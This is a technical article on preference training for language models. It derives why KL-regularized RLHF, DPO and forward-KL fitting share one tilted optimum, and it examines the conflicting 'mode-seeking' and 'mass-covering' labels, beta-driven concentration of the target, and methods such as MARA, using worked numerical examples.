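# What "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" predict about preference training when the objectives share one optimum

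## The two KL divergences, the three objectives and the conflicting labels

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgments about which of two responses is better. It usually comes after pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on good example answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A simpler and widely used alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

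Researchers often classify preference-training methods as mode-seeking or mass-covering, depending on how the trained model relates to a target distribution over responses. A mode-seeking method concentrates probability on some of the target's high-probability regions and neglects others. A mass-covering method, sometimes called "mode-covering" or "mean-seeking", puts probability wherever the target does, even if some of it lands where the target has little. People use these labels to predict that mode-seeking methods will produce sharper, less varied output, and that mass-covering methods will produce more varied output with more bad answers.

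The published labels for DPO contradict each other. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) identifies DPO with the forward KL divergence and calls the result mean-seeking. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classes DPO as mode-seeking, along with other contrastive methods that push down the likelihood of rejected responses. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025) also describes DPO as mode-seeking, but for a different reason, which is that the term holding the model near its starting point is a reverse KL divergence.

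The disagreement continues in later work. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) repeats the forward-KL reading for diffusion models, which many image generators use, and offers a reverse-KL method as a fix. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the reverse-KL reading and offers other divergences to increase coverage. A developer who followed both papers would try to correct DPO in opposite directions.

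### Policies, preferences and three objectives

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. We call π the policy. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before preference training. A reward r(x, y) is a number that measures how good the response is. Nobody observes the reward directly, so training needs an assumption that relates it to the choices people make between two responses.

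The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which y₁ beats y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one unit higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is three units higher has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the preferences.

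KL-regularized RLHF has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model that makes the recorded preferences as likely as possible. They then sample responses from the policy, score them with the reward model, and adjust the policy to raise the average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL regularizer, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. This second stage is on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the current policy rather than a fixed dataset.

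DPO needs neither the separate reward model nor the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues start from the policy that solves the RLHF problem and read the reward off it: up to a constant for each prompt, the reward equals β times the log ratio of that policy to the reference model. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant and leaves a loss on the policy alone:

L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log (π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log (π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ].

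Here y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and E is the average over a fixed dataset of comparisons. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are zero and each comparison contributes log 2, or about 0.693, to the loss. If β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that comparison falls to about 0.626.

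Forward-KL fitting is the closest of the three objectives to ordinary supervised learning. It samples responses from the reference model, weights each by exp(r/β), and trains the policy to maximize their weighted log-likelihood. Reward-weighted regression uses weights of this form, and Tajwar and colleagues show that offline weighted-likelihood methods optimize a forward KL.

With unlimited data, an unrestricted model and complete optimization, all three procedures arrive at the same distribution, the tilted target π*. It is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), which is the reference model with each response reweighted by its exponentiated reward. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that the methods in theory aim at identical optimal policies, though getting there "would require full data coverage and infinite computation". Ji and colleagues likewise say that both KL directions lead to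 one analytic solution. The disagreement over labels is thus about what happens when at least one of the conditions fails, and the papers do not all address the same failure.

### Two directions of one divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions by averaging the log of their ratio. The average has to run over one of the two, and the choice makes the divergence asymmetric. With the tilted target and the policy, the two directions are

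forward KL: KL(π*‖π) = Σ_y π*(y|x) log (π*(y|x) / π(y|x)),

reverse KL: KL(π‖π*) = Σ_y π(y|x) log (π(y|x) / π*(y|x)).

Forward KL averages over responses drawn from the target. It grows without limit as the policy's probability goes to zero on a response that the target produces. Reverse KL averages over responses drawn from the policy, so a region that the policy never visits adds nothing, even if the target puts much of its probability there. Reverse KL is large when the policy puts probability where the target has almost none. Both divergences are zero if and only if the policy equals the target.

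Papers do not use the names consistently. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), which trains small models to imitate larger ones, follows the convention above and uses "forward" for the divergence that averages over the distribution to be imitated. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) swaps the names, using "Forward-KL" in both the main text and the appendix for the divergence that averages over the policy. The behavioral labels can also be swapped. One sentence in *On-policy Distillation* matches "the reverse and forward KL" with "mean and mode-seeking behavior", in that order, although a later passage correctly gives reverse KL as an example of a mode-seeking divergence. It is safest to identify a divergence by the distribution it averages over, not by its name.

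A second source of confusion is which distribution the policy is compared with. The KL regularizer in RLHF, KL(π‖π_ref), has the reverse form because it averages over the policy, but it measures distance from the reference model, not from the tilted target. Omura and colleagues call this term "mode-seeking", as does *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, which calls KL(π_ref‖π) "mode-covering". Yet Rafailov and colleagues include the regularizer partly to keep responses diverse and prevent collapse onto single high-reward answers, which is nearly the opposite of mode-seeking.

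These descriptions are compatible because they compare the KL(π‖π_ref) penalty with different alternatives. Compared with maximizing reward without a penalty, where the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring responses, the KL(π‖π_ref) penalty spreads probability out. Compared with a KL(π_ref‖π) penalty, it allows the policy to put much less probability on some responses that the reference model produces. Neither comparison involves the distance between the policy and the tilted target, so neither bears on whether DPO approximates that target in the forward or the reverse KL sense.

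### One Gaussian fitted to two

The words "seeking" and "covering" come from a textbook exercise. The task is to fit a single Gaussian to an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means −3 and 3, each with variance 1.

Minimizing forward KL means making samples from the target as likely as possible under the fitted curve. The Gaussian that does this has the target's own mean, 0, and variance, 10. Of that variance, 1 comes from the spread within each component and 9 from the squared distance of each center from zero. The fitted curve therefore peaks at zero, between the target's two humps. Its density there is 0.126, compared with the target's 0.004, so it produces values near zero almost thirty times as often as the target does.

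Reverse KL gives a different answer. A Gaussian sitting on the right-hand component draws nearly all its values near 3. There the target's density is half that of the Gaussian, since the other half of the target's probability is on the left. The log ratio is close to log 2 wherever the Gaussian puts its mass, and the whole cost of ignoring half the target is about 0.69. The left-hand component does equally well. Working out both divergences for both fits gives:

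| Fitted Gaussian | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10), over both humps | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| N(3, 1), on one hump | 8.31 | 0.69 |

Forward KL is much higher for the narrow fit, because half the target's draws fall around −3, where N(3, 1) has almost no density. Reverse KL is lower for the narrow fit, but only by a quarter of a unit.

Moving the two components inward, to −2 and 2, is enough to reverse this small margin. The target still has two humps, but the Gaussian that minimizes reverse KL is now broad, with mean 0 and variance about 4.2. Its reverse KL is 0.23, compared with 0.63 for N(2, 1). Minimizing forward KL gives a similar Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 5. Omura and colleagues observe the same thing in their own experiment, where the reverse-KL fit to a two-Gaussian mixture is broad and looks mode-covering. They conclude that reverse KL alone does not guarantee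 mode-seeking, and they add a parameter to DPO that lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probability is. So even in the example that gave the labels their meaning, the behavior depends on the distance between the humps as well as the direction of the divergence.

The two divergences favor different fits because the model is restricted to one Gaussian. A mixture of two Gaussians could match the target exactly, which would bring both divergences to zero and leave no difference for the labels to describe. Agarwal and colleagues accordingly tie the two behaviors to a "model capacity mismatch". *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) states explicitly that the two directions are equivalent given enough capacity and exact optimization to the global optimum, and argues that these conditions rarely hold when a small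 model imitates a large one.

This picture may not carry over to language models. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, call it the canonical example but an "imperfect proxy", because it is continuous and involves no neural network, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. They also show that the gradients of the two divergences agree to first order when the trained model is close to its target. In their toy model, a single softmax layer has to reproduce multiple next-token distributions at once. Training it with either divergence gives it nearly the target's entropy, as long as there are few enough distributions to fit.

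The expected behavior can also reverse when the fitted distribution has more than one mode. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers a model that has old knowledge in one mode and is learning a new task in another. In the book's illustration, the forward-KL fit stretches toward the new target and moves probability mass out of the old mode, while the reverse-KL fit moves the new mode and leaves the old one alone. Someone who knew only the labels might expect forward KL, the "mass-covering" divergence, to preserve the old mode.

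### Four things a label might describe

People who call a training method mode-seeking may be describing the shape of the tilted target. A small β gives a sharp target under any of the three objectives. At β = 0.2, if one response scores one unit above another, the tilt multiplies its relative probability by e⁵, about 148. A policy that gives almost the same answer every time may have reached such a target. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes reverse KL as concentrating probability on a few high-reward responses, but the target alone could account for that effect.

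Ji and colleagues use the label differently, to describe the best fit a limited model can reach. Their argument for calling the objective mean-seeking starts from a proof linking a generalized DPO loss to forward KL, and adds the premise that a model generating text token by token cannot represent every tilted target. They illustrate it with a policy that has one peak and a target that has many, as in the Gaussian exercise. If the model can represent the target, this argument no longer supports the label.

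A label might also describe what finite data determine. The DPO loss depends on each comparison only through the difference between two log ratios. A policy that doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one therefore gets the same loss as one that leaves the preferred response unchanged and cuts the rejected one to a quarter. The two policies leave different amounts of probability for responses outside the comparison, and the loss on that pair does not determine how that probability should be distributed. With a fixed and incomplete dataset, a narrow policy and a broad one may therefore fit equally well.

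The remaining possibility is the path that training takes. Tajwar and colleagues use "mode-seeking" in this sense, to mean that probability builds up faster on a subset of high-reward responses during learning. They accept that both divergences reach the same distribution at convergence in the simple setting they analyze, but they study the earlier steps because practitioners usually stop before convergence. The path can also affect the result at convergence. For the mixture at −3 and 3, reverse KL has a third local minimum besides the two narrow fits, a Gaussian centered on zero with variance about 7.5 and a reverse KL of 0.84. Gradient descent from N(0, 10) ends at this minimum, which peaks between the mixture's two peaks, even though the narrow fits are better.

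## Step one: work out the distribution the objective targets

Each of these meanings compares a trained policy with a target, so the first step is to find that target. It is the population optimum, the policy that minimizes the expected loss given unlimited data and a model that can represent any policy. Deriving it takes only a little algebra for each of the three objectives.

One small example will serve for all three. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and 1, and β = 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(r/β) gives 1.087, 0.4 and 0.544. These add up to Z = 2.031, and dividing by Z gives the tilted target:

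π* = (0.535, 0.197, 0.268).

A and C have the same reward, so π* keeps the reference model's two-to-one ratio between them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer each of A and C to B with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and they split evenly between A and C.

An unrestricted policy can set its probabilities separately for each prompt, so the derivations treat one prompt at a time and omit x from the notation.

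### KL-regularized RLHF

The second stage of RLHF maximizes the average reward minus the penalty:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log (π(y) / π_ref(y)).

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator is the tilted target before normalization, Z π*(y), where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Substituting this, and using the fact that the policy's probabilities add up to one, gives

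J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z depends on the reference model and the reward but not on the policy. The KL divergence is zero only at π*, so π* is the only maximizer. Rafailov and colleagues give this derivation in their appendix. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the identity for every distribution over responses, so maximizing J within a restricted class of policies still means minimizing reverse KL to π*. This matters when the model cannot represent the target.

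In the example, the reference model has an average reward of 0.6 and no penalty, so J = 0.6. The tilted target has an average reward of 0.803 and a penalty of 0.095, so J = 0.709, which is log Z. A policy that drops B and keeps A and C at two to one gets the full reward of 1 but has a penalty of 0.511, so J = 0.489, which is worse than no training. The reference model falls short of the maximum by about 0.11 and the policy without B by about 0.22. These shortfalls are their reverse KL divergences to π*.

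### DPO

For DPO, take one pair of responses. Let p be the true probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂, and let q be the probability that the policy implies:

q = σ( β log (π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β log (π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) ).

With unlimited data, y₁ wins a fraction p of the comparisons and y₂ wins the rest. The average loss on the pair is then a cross-entropy,

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

This equals the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, plus the KL divergence from that coin to one that lands heads with probability q. Only the divergence depends on the policy, and it is zero when q = p. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general version, that the whole pairwise loss is a constant plus an average of these divergences, weighted by how often each pair is compared in the data. Each divergence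 is between distributions over the two possible outcomes of a comparison. It is not a KL divergence between distributions over responses, in either direction.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, p = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so q = p requires the policy's implied reward difference to equal the true one. If this holds for every pair, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and r(y) differ by the same constant c for all responses. Solving for the policy gives

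π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) exp(c/β).

The probabilities must add up to one, so exp(c/β) = 1/Z and the policy is π*.

At π*, the implied rewards in the example are 0.291, −0.709 and 0.291, which are the true rewards minus log Z. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among rewards that differ only by a constant, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref). If people compare the three pairs equally often, the expected loss is 0.693 at the reference model and 0.619 at π*. The expected loss can't go lower because people's choices are random, so a training loss below 0.619 would reflect chance patterns in the recorded labels.

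Between any two responses, the target's odds are the reference model's odds times the preference odds raised to the power 1/β, or (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). For A and B, the reference odds are 1 and the preference odds are 0.731/0.269, or 2.72, which matches the target's odds of 0.535/0.197. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that perfectly optimized DPO and perfectly optimized RLHF agree on this ratio, given the true preference probabilities and a sufficiently expressive model.

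### Forward-KL fitting

The forward KL splits into two sums:

KL(π*‖π) = Σ_y π*(y) log π*(y) − Σ_y π*(y) log π(y).

The policy appears only in the sum on the right, which is the expected log-likelihood of responses drawn from the target, π*. Minimizing forward KL is therefore the same as ordinary supervised fine-tuning on samples from π*, and the best policy is π*. Su and colleagues write the loss in this form.

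Sampling from π* directly is hard, because Z is a sum over every possible response. Forward-KL fitting avoids this by weighting samples from the reference model:

Σ_y π*(y) log π(y) = (1/Z) Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) log π(y).

The factor 1/Z rescales the objective without moving its maximum. In the example, 1,000 samples from the reference model would contain about 400 copies of A, 400 of B and 200 of C. The weights are 2.718, 1 and 2.718, so the weighted counts are 1,087, 400 and 544. Maximum likelihood sets the probabilities of A, B and C to their shares of the weighted total, which again gives 0.535, 0.197 and 0.268.

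### The conditions behind the shared optimum

| Condition | Where it applies | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can represent π* | All three methods | Each objective can settle on a different approximation |
| Training reaches the global optimum | All three methods | The result depends on the starting point and the stopping time |
| β, the reference model and the reward match | All three methods | The targets themselves differ |
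| π_ref(y) > 0 for every response | All three methods | π* gives a missing response zero probability, whatever its reward |
| Comparisons connect all responses, and no preference is certain | DPO, and any reward model fitted to comparisons | The loss leaves some probabilities undetermined or has no finite optimum |

Derivations usually assume an unrestricted policy, but the policy only needs to be able to represent the target distribution. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) trained a three-response policy with DPO and with RLHF using the true reward, and added the same weight-decay penalty to both. The difference between the two trained policies was negligible without the penalty and grew considerably as the penalty increased. Early stopping, dropout and limited capacity also act as constraints, they note, so real training never meets the condition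 exactly.

A mismatch in β is easy to mistake for an effect of the divergence. If DPO uses β = 0.5 in the example while RLHF uses β = 1, DPO's target becomes (0.611, 0.083, 0.306). B then gets less than half the probability it has in RLHF's target, which might look like mode-seeking. Doubling a learned reward before the RLHF stage would have the same effect as halving β, whereas adding a constant to it would leave the target unchanged. Changing the definition of the reward also changes the target. Identity preference optimization (IPO), for example, uses a response's average probability of winning as its reward, as Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explicit Preference Optimization*.

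Language models normally give every token sequence some positive probability, so the support condition holds in theory. But this does little to help forward-KL fitting in practice if a good response is so unlikely under the reference model that it never appears in the samples. When there are infinitely many possible responses, Z must also be finite, which Dymetman guarantees by assuming the reward is bounded above.

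The comparisons don't need to include every pair. If people compare A with B and B with C, those two reward differences determine the difference between A and C. If they compare only A with C, any policy that gives A twice the probability of C minimizes the DPO loss, including both (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.02, 0.97, 0.01). Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that a global ranking requires connected comparisons. This condition is often implicit in the population argument, because every pair eventually appears if both responses in each comparison come from a reference model with full support.

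Preference probabilities must also be strictly between 0 and 1. A dataset with one label per pair records every preference as certain, so the loss on each pair keeps falling as the implied reward difference grows. Hu, He and Wipf show that DPO's unconstrained minimizers then do not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of β. The data condition fails here even if people's actual preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

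When all the conditions hold, KL direction cannot make the three methods differ in coverage. In the example, all three give B a probability of 0.197. If a DPO policy is narrower than an RLHF policy, either the targets differed or at least one other condition failed.

### Two claims that DPO has a different target

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the equivalence even at the population level. It argues that the equivalence holds only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the human-preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. It also argues that the two methods optimize fundamentally different objectives if the reference model strongly favors the rejected response.

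A two-response case can test this claim. Suppose the reference model gives the better response a probability of 0.1 and the worse one 0.9, with a reward difference of 1 and β = 1. The tilted target is (0.232, 0.768), which still favors the worse response, so the condition fails. Yet a policy equal to this target has an implied reward difference of log(0.232/0.1) − log(0.768/0.9) = 1, which is correct. The policy therefore predicts people's choices exactly and minimizes the expected DPO loss. It also maximizes the RLHF objective. DPO's derivation requires the correct reward difference, but the target does not have to rank the responses as people do.

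Yang and colleagues describe DPO as maximizing its advantage over the reference model. With unlimited Bradley–Terry data, however, the worse response still wins 27% of the comparisons, which keeps the implied difference from growing past 1. Their argument does support a narrower claim, that a policy can lower its DPO loss while still favoring the response people like less. They acknowledge that RLHF can also end with such a policy. This happens because the two methods share a target, and changing the KL direction would not fix it.

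Su and colleagues raise a different objection, based on comparing DPO with a loss that samples its pairs from the current policy. They find an extra term because DPO's pairs come from a fixed dataset, and conclude that this shifts DPO's target away from π*. But two different losses can have the same minimizer. Changing the source of the pairs changes the weight on each one, and under the Bradley–Terry model π* achieves the lowest possible loss on every pair. It therefore minimizes the average under any weights, and it is the only minimizer if the pairs with positive weight connect all the responses. When no policy can fit every pair, the minimizer can depend on the weights.

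### Preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model

A policy may be unable to fit every pair because no set of rewards can produce the preferences. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give an exact test based on the log-odds of each preference, log(p/(1 − p)). Preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model if and only if, for every three responses A, B and C, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to zero. A larger model cannot fit preferences that fail this test, because the reward differences between three responses, taken in the same order, always add up to zero.

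The Bradley–Terry model can fail to fit preferences even when they produce a consistent ranking. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.731, and B to C with the same probability. Each preference has log-odds of 1, and log-odds add under the model, so the predicted probability of preferring A to C is σ(2) = 0.881. If the actual probability is 0.8, the majority preferences still rank A first and C last, but the model can't match all three probabilities. Fang and colleagues point out that n responses have n(n − 1)/2 separate preference probabilities but only n − 1 free reward differences. For 100 responses, that is 4,950 probabilities and 99 reward differences.

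DPO and RLHF target the same policy if the reward model and DPO use the same loss on the same comparisons and neither is restricted. DPO's loss is the reward model's loss rewritten in terms of the policy, so the best-fitting reward corresponds to the best-fitting policy. RLHF's second stage tilts the reference model by that reward, which produces DPO's policy. Forward-KL fitting gives the same policy if its weights use the same fitted reward.

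The meaning of the shared optimum changes. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fitted model is a projection, the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the preferences, with closeness weighted by how often the data compare each pair. Changing which pairs are compared can therefore change the policy, even if nobody's preferences change.

Pooling people with different tastes can produce an extreme case. Suppose a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. With the same reference model and β = 1, the shared optimum depends on the pairs in the dataset:

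| Pairs in the dataset | Fitted exp(r) for A, B, C, up to scale | Shared optimum |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 4, 2, 1 | (0.615, 0.308, 0.077) |
| B–C and C–A | 1, 4, 2 | (0.167, 0.667, 0.167) |
| C–A and A–B | 2, 1, 4 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) |
| All three, equally often | 1, 1, 1 | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |

In the last row, the conflicting preferences cancel and training leaves the reference model unchanged. In the second row, B receives two thirds of the probability. If one team trained DPO on the B–C and C–A comparisons and another fitted a reward model to all three pairs, the DPO policy would be much more concentrated than the other team's. A fair comparison of coverage therefore needs both methods to be trained on the same pairs in the same proportions.

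## Step two: see how concentrated that target already is

A policy can match its target exactly and still give nearly the same answer every time. Suppose the reward of C in the running example drops from 1 to 0.9, and β is 0.01. The tilted target then gives A a probability of 99.998%. A policy that matches this target covers all of its modes, but it will almost never produce C, even though C is nearly as good as A.

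"Mode" is ambiguous here because the target has one high-probability response but the reward function has two high-reward responses. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) defines modes by reward, and calls a target multimodal if every high-reward response has a high probability under it. The paper concludes that common training settings often specify a target that is not multimodal in this sense. Successful training can then reduce a policy's diversity, because it brings the policy close to that target.

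Checking a target for this problem takes one formula. Dividing π*(y₁) by π*(y₂) cancels Z, and taking logs gives

log (π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

The reference model contributes a fixed amount, and β scales only the reward difference.

### Small reward gaps become large probability gaps

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model, the ratio of their probabilities under the target is exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β). GX-Chen and colleagues take a reward difference of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. The better response is then e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 means people choose the better response only 52.5% of the time.

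*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that β in RLHF and DPO usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1. The target therefore raises preference odds to a power between 10 and 100. In the paper's example, 80% of people prefer one of two responses. If the reference model gives the two equal probability, the target at β = 0.1 puts 99.9999% of the probability on the majority's choice. A 55–45 split becomes 88–12 at β = 0.1, and more than 500 million to one at β = 0.01.

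Whether this sharpening is a fault depends on why people disagree. If they hold different views, as in Slocum and colleagues' example of how to reduce income inequality, the target nearly eliminates the minority view. If the disagreement comes from random errors, favoring the majority removes noise, as a vote would. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. Raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in their training dataset, and much of that disagreement may be noise.

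*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL-regularized optimum gives every response a positive probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a positive probability can be extremely small. In the opening example, lowering β to 0.001 leaves C with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a related result for reasoning strategies, defined as groups of responses that training reinforces or suppresses together. The optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy once that strategy's reward lead is large enough relative to β. By the ratio formula, a strategy with 10% of the reference model's probability gets 99% of the optimum's once its lead is 6.8β, or 0.68 at β = 0.1.

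Their theorem assumes that each strategy has a fixed reward. The target can be much less concentrated if training also makes the solutions within each strategy more accurate. Suppose two strategies are equally likely under the reference model and succeed 90% and 60% of the time. With these success rates as fixed rewards and β = 0.1, the target favors the better strategy by e³, or about 20 to 1. If each solution instead earns 1 when correct and 0 when incorrect, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, because the target puts almost no probability on either strategy's incorrect solutions.

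### Equal rewards preserve the reference model's imbalance

When two responses have the same reward, the reward term is zero, so their probability ratio stays as it was in the reference model at any β. In the original example, lowering β pushes B's probability toward zero but leaves A twice as likely as C, so the target approaches two thirds A and one third C.

Equal rewards are common in training on mathematics and code, where an automatic checker gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. If the reference model makes one correct solution 1,000 times as likely as another, the target does too, however weak the penalty is.

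If the rarer response also has the higher reward, the two are equally likely at one value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues simulate this case with rewards of 0.75 and 1 and log reference probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The formula puts the crossover at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the higher-reward response becomes the more probable one as β falls from 0.15 to 0.10. Below about β = 0.06, it is more than ten times as likely as the other.

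### Changing the reward to balance good responses

GX-Chen and colleagues use the crossover condition to design a more even target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), starts with a reward threshold for good responses. From the sampled responses that meet it, the method picks the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every good response y with

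r(z) + β log (π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

Other rewards stay the same. The log term cancels the reference model's imbalance, so all good responses have the same probability under the new target. In the running example, A is the anchor and C's reward rises from 1 to 1.693 at β = 1. The target changes from (0.535, 0.197, 0.268) to (0.422, 0.155, 0.422). At β = 0.1, C's reward rises only to 1.069, and A and C each get almost exactly half the probability.

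The even split applies to individual responses rather than ideas. If a thousand wordings of one idea meet the threshold and only one wording of another does, the first idea still gets a thousand times as much probability. MARA also removes the reference model's influence over responses above the threshold, so it can promote a rare, bad response that the reward model overrates.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce either 1 or 2 at random. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct. Without MARA, all but one run collapsed onto a single answer across a range of β values and random seeds. Most collapsed onto 1, which the original model was more likely to produce. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced the two numbers almost equally often.

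The target alone can't explain all of these collapses. Both answers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the original model's ratio between them, and a run that produces only the answer 2 has moved away from its target. MARA's success shows that changing the target helps, but it doesn't show that the target caused every collapse.

The creative-writing experiment used Qwen3-1.7B and a learned reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues compared MARA with two on-policy methods, GRPO and RLOO, which score each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. They then generated ten responses to each test prompt, scored them with a separate reward model, and estimated how many distinct ideas the responses contained and how much they differed in meaning.

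| Model | Test reward | Distinct ideas | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.166 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.317 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.280 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, KL(π‖π_ref) penalty | 1.451 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, KL(π_ref‖π) penalty | 1.604 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Both versions of MARA earned more reward than the other methods, but the evidence on diversity is less consistent. The standard errors for distinct ideas are about 0.25, so the gain from 3.88 to 4.14 could be chance, while the gain to 4.62 is less likely to be. On semantic diversity, neither version came close to the model before training.

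GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method for models that write molecules as text. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein with drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, and each run could evaluate 10,000 molecules. On one task, the number of unique molecules scoring at least 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834. On a task that allowed only one common type of reaction, it rose from 5,433 to 5,635. A measure of how many structurally different groups the molecules covered fell from 67 to 59 on the first task and barely changed on the second.

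These figures come from one setting of the weight on the reward. Across three settings, two tasks and two score thresholds, MARA found more high-scoring molecules than REINVENT in nine of twelve comparisons. REINVENT did better in three of the four comparisons at the middle setting. MARA therefore helped somewhat to find distinct high-scoring molecules, but it did not broaden the range of structures.

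### Reversing the KL regularizer changes the target

So far the penalty has been β KL(π‖π_ref). Some methods use β KL(π_ref‖π) instead, often because forward KL has a reputation for covering mass. This change gives the policy a different distribution to fit, which is not the same as fitting π* by forward KL.

To find that distribution, maximize

J_f(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β Σ_y π_ref(y) log (π_ref(y)/π(y)).

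At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective. Its derivative must therefore have the same value, λ, for every response:

r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = λ, so π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)).

λ must be higher than every reward to keep the probabilities positive. Raising it lowers all of them, so only one value makes them add up to one. In the example with rewards 1, 0 and 1, setting β = 1 gives λ = 1.775. The two regularizers produce these targets for A, B and C:

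| β | KL(π‖π_ref) penalty | KL(π_ref‖π) penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.535, 0.197, 0.268) | (0.516, 0.225, 0.258) |
| 0.1 | (0.667, 0.00003, 0.333) | (0.642, 0.038, 0.321) |
| 0.01 | (0.667, 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, 0.333) | (0.664, 0.004, 0.332) |

At β = 0.1, the low-reward response keeps 3.8% of the probability under the forward-KL regularizer and 0.003% under the usual reverse-KL one. Under both, one good response remains twice as likely as the other. In this case, the supposedly mass-covering regularizer leaves more probability on the bad response without making the less likely good response any more likely.

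Even the difference in B comes from how strongly each target favors reward. With only two reward levels, each regularizer can produce any target the other can, at a different β. For example, the forward-KL regularizer at β = 0.1 has the same target as the usual regularizer at β = 0.353. Comparing them at the same β can make a weaker preference for reward look like an effect of KL direction.

With more reward levels, the supposedly mode-seeking reverse-KL regularizer can cover a near-best response far better than the forward-KL regularizer does, even when both give the bad response the same probability. If C's reward is 0.9 and β = 0.01, the forward-KL target gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.977, 0.004 and 0.019. At β = 0.19, the reverse-KL target also gives B 0.4%, but it gives C about 23%.

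The forward-KL regularizer can give probability to a response that the reference model never produces. If we add a response D with a reference probability of zero and a reward of 2, and set β = 1, the optimum is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), whereas the tilted target gives D zero probability. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this can happen only if the missing response has a higher reward than every response the reference model can produce.

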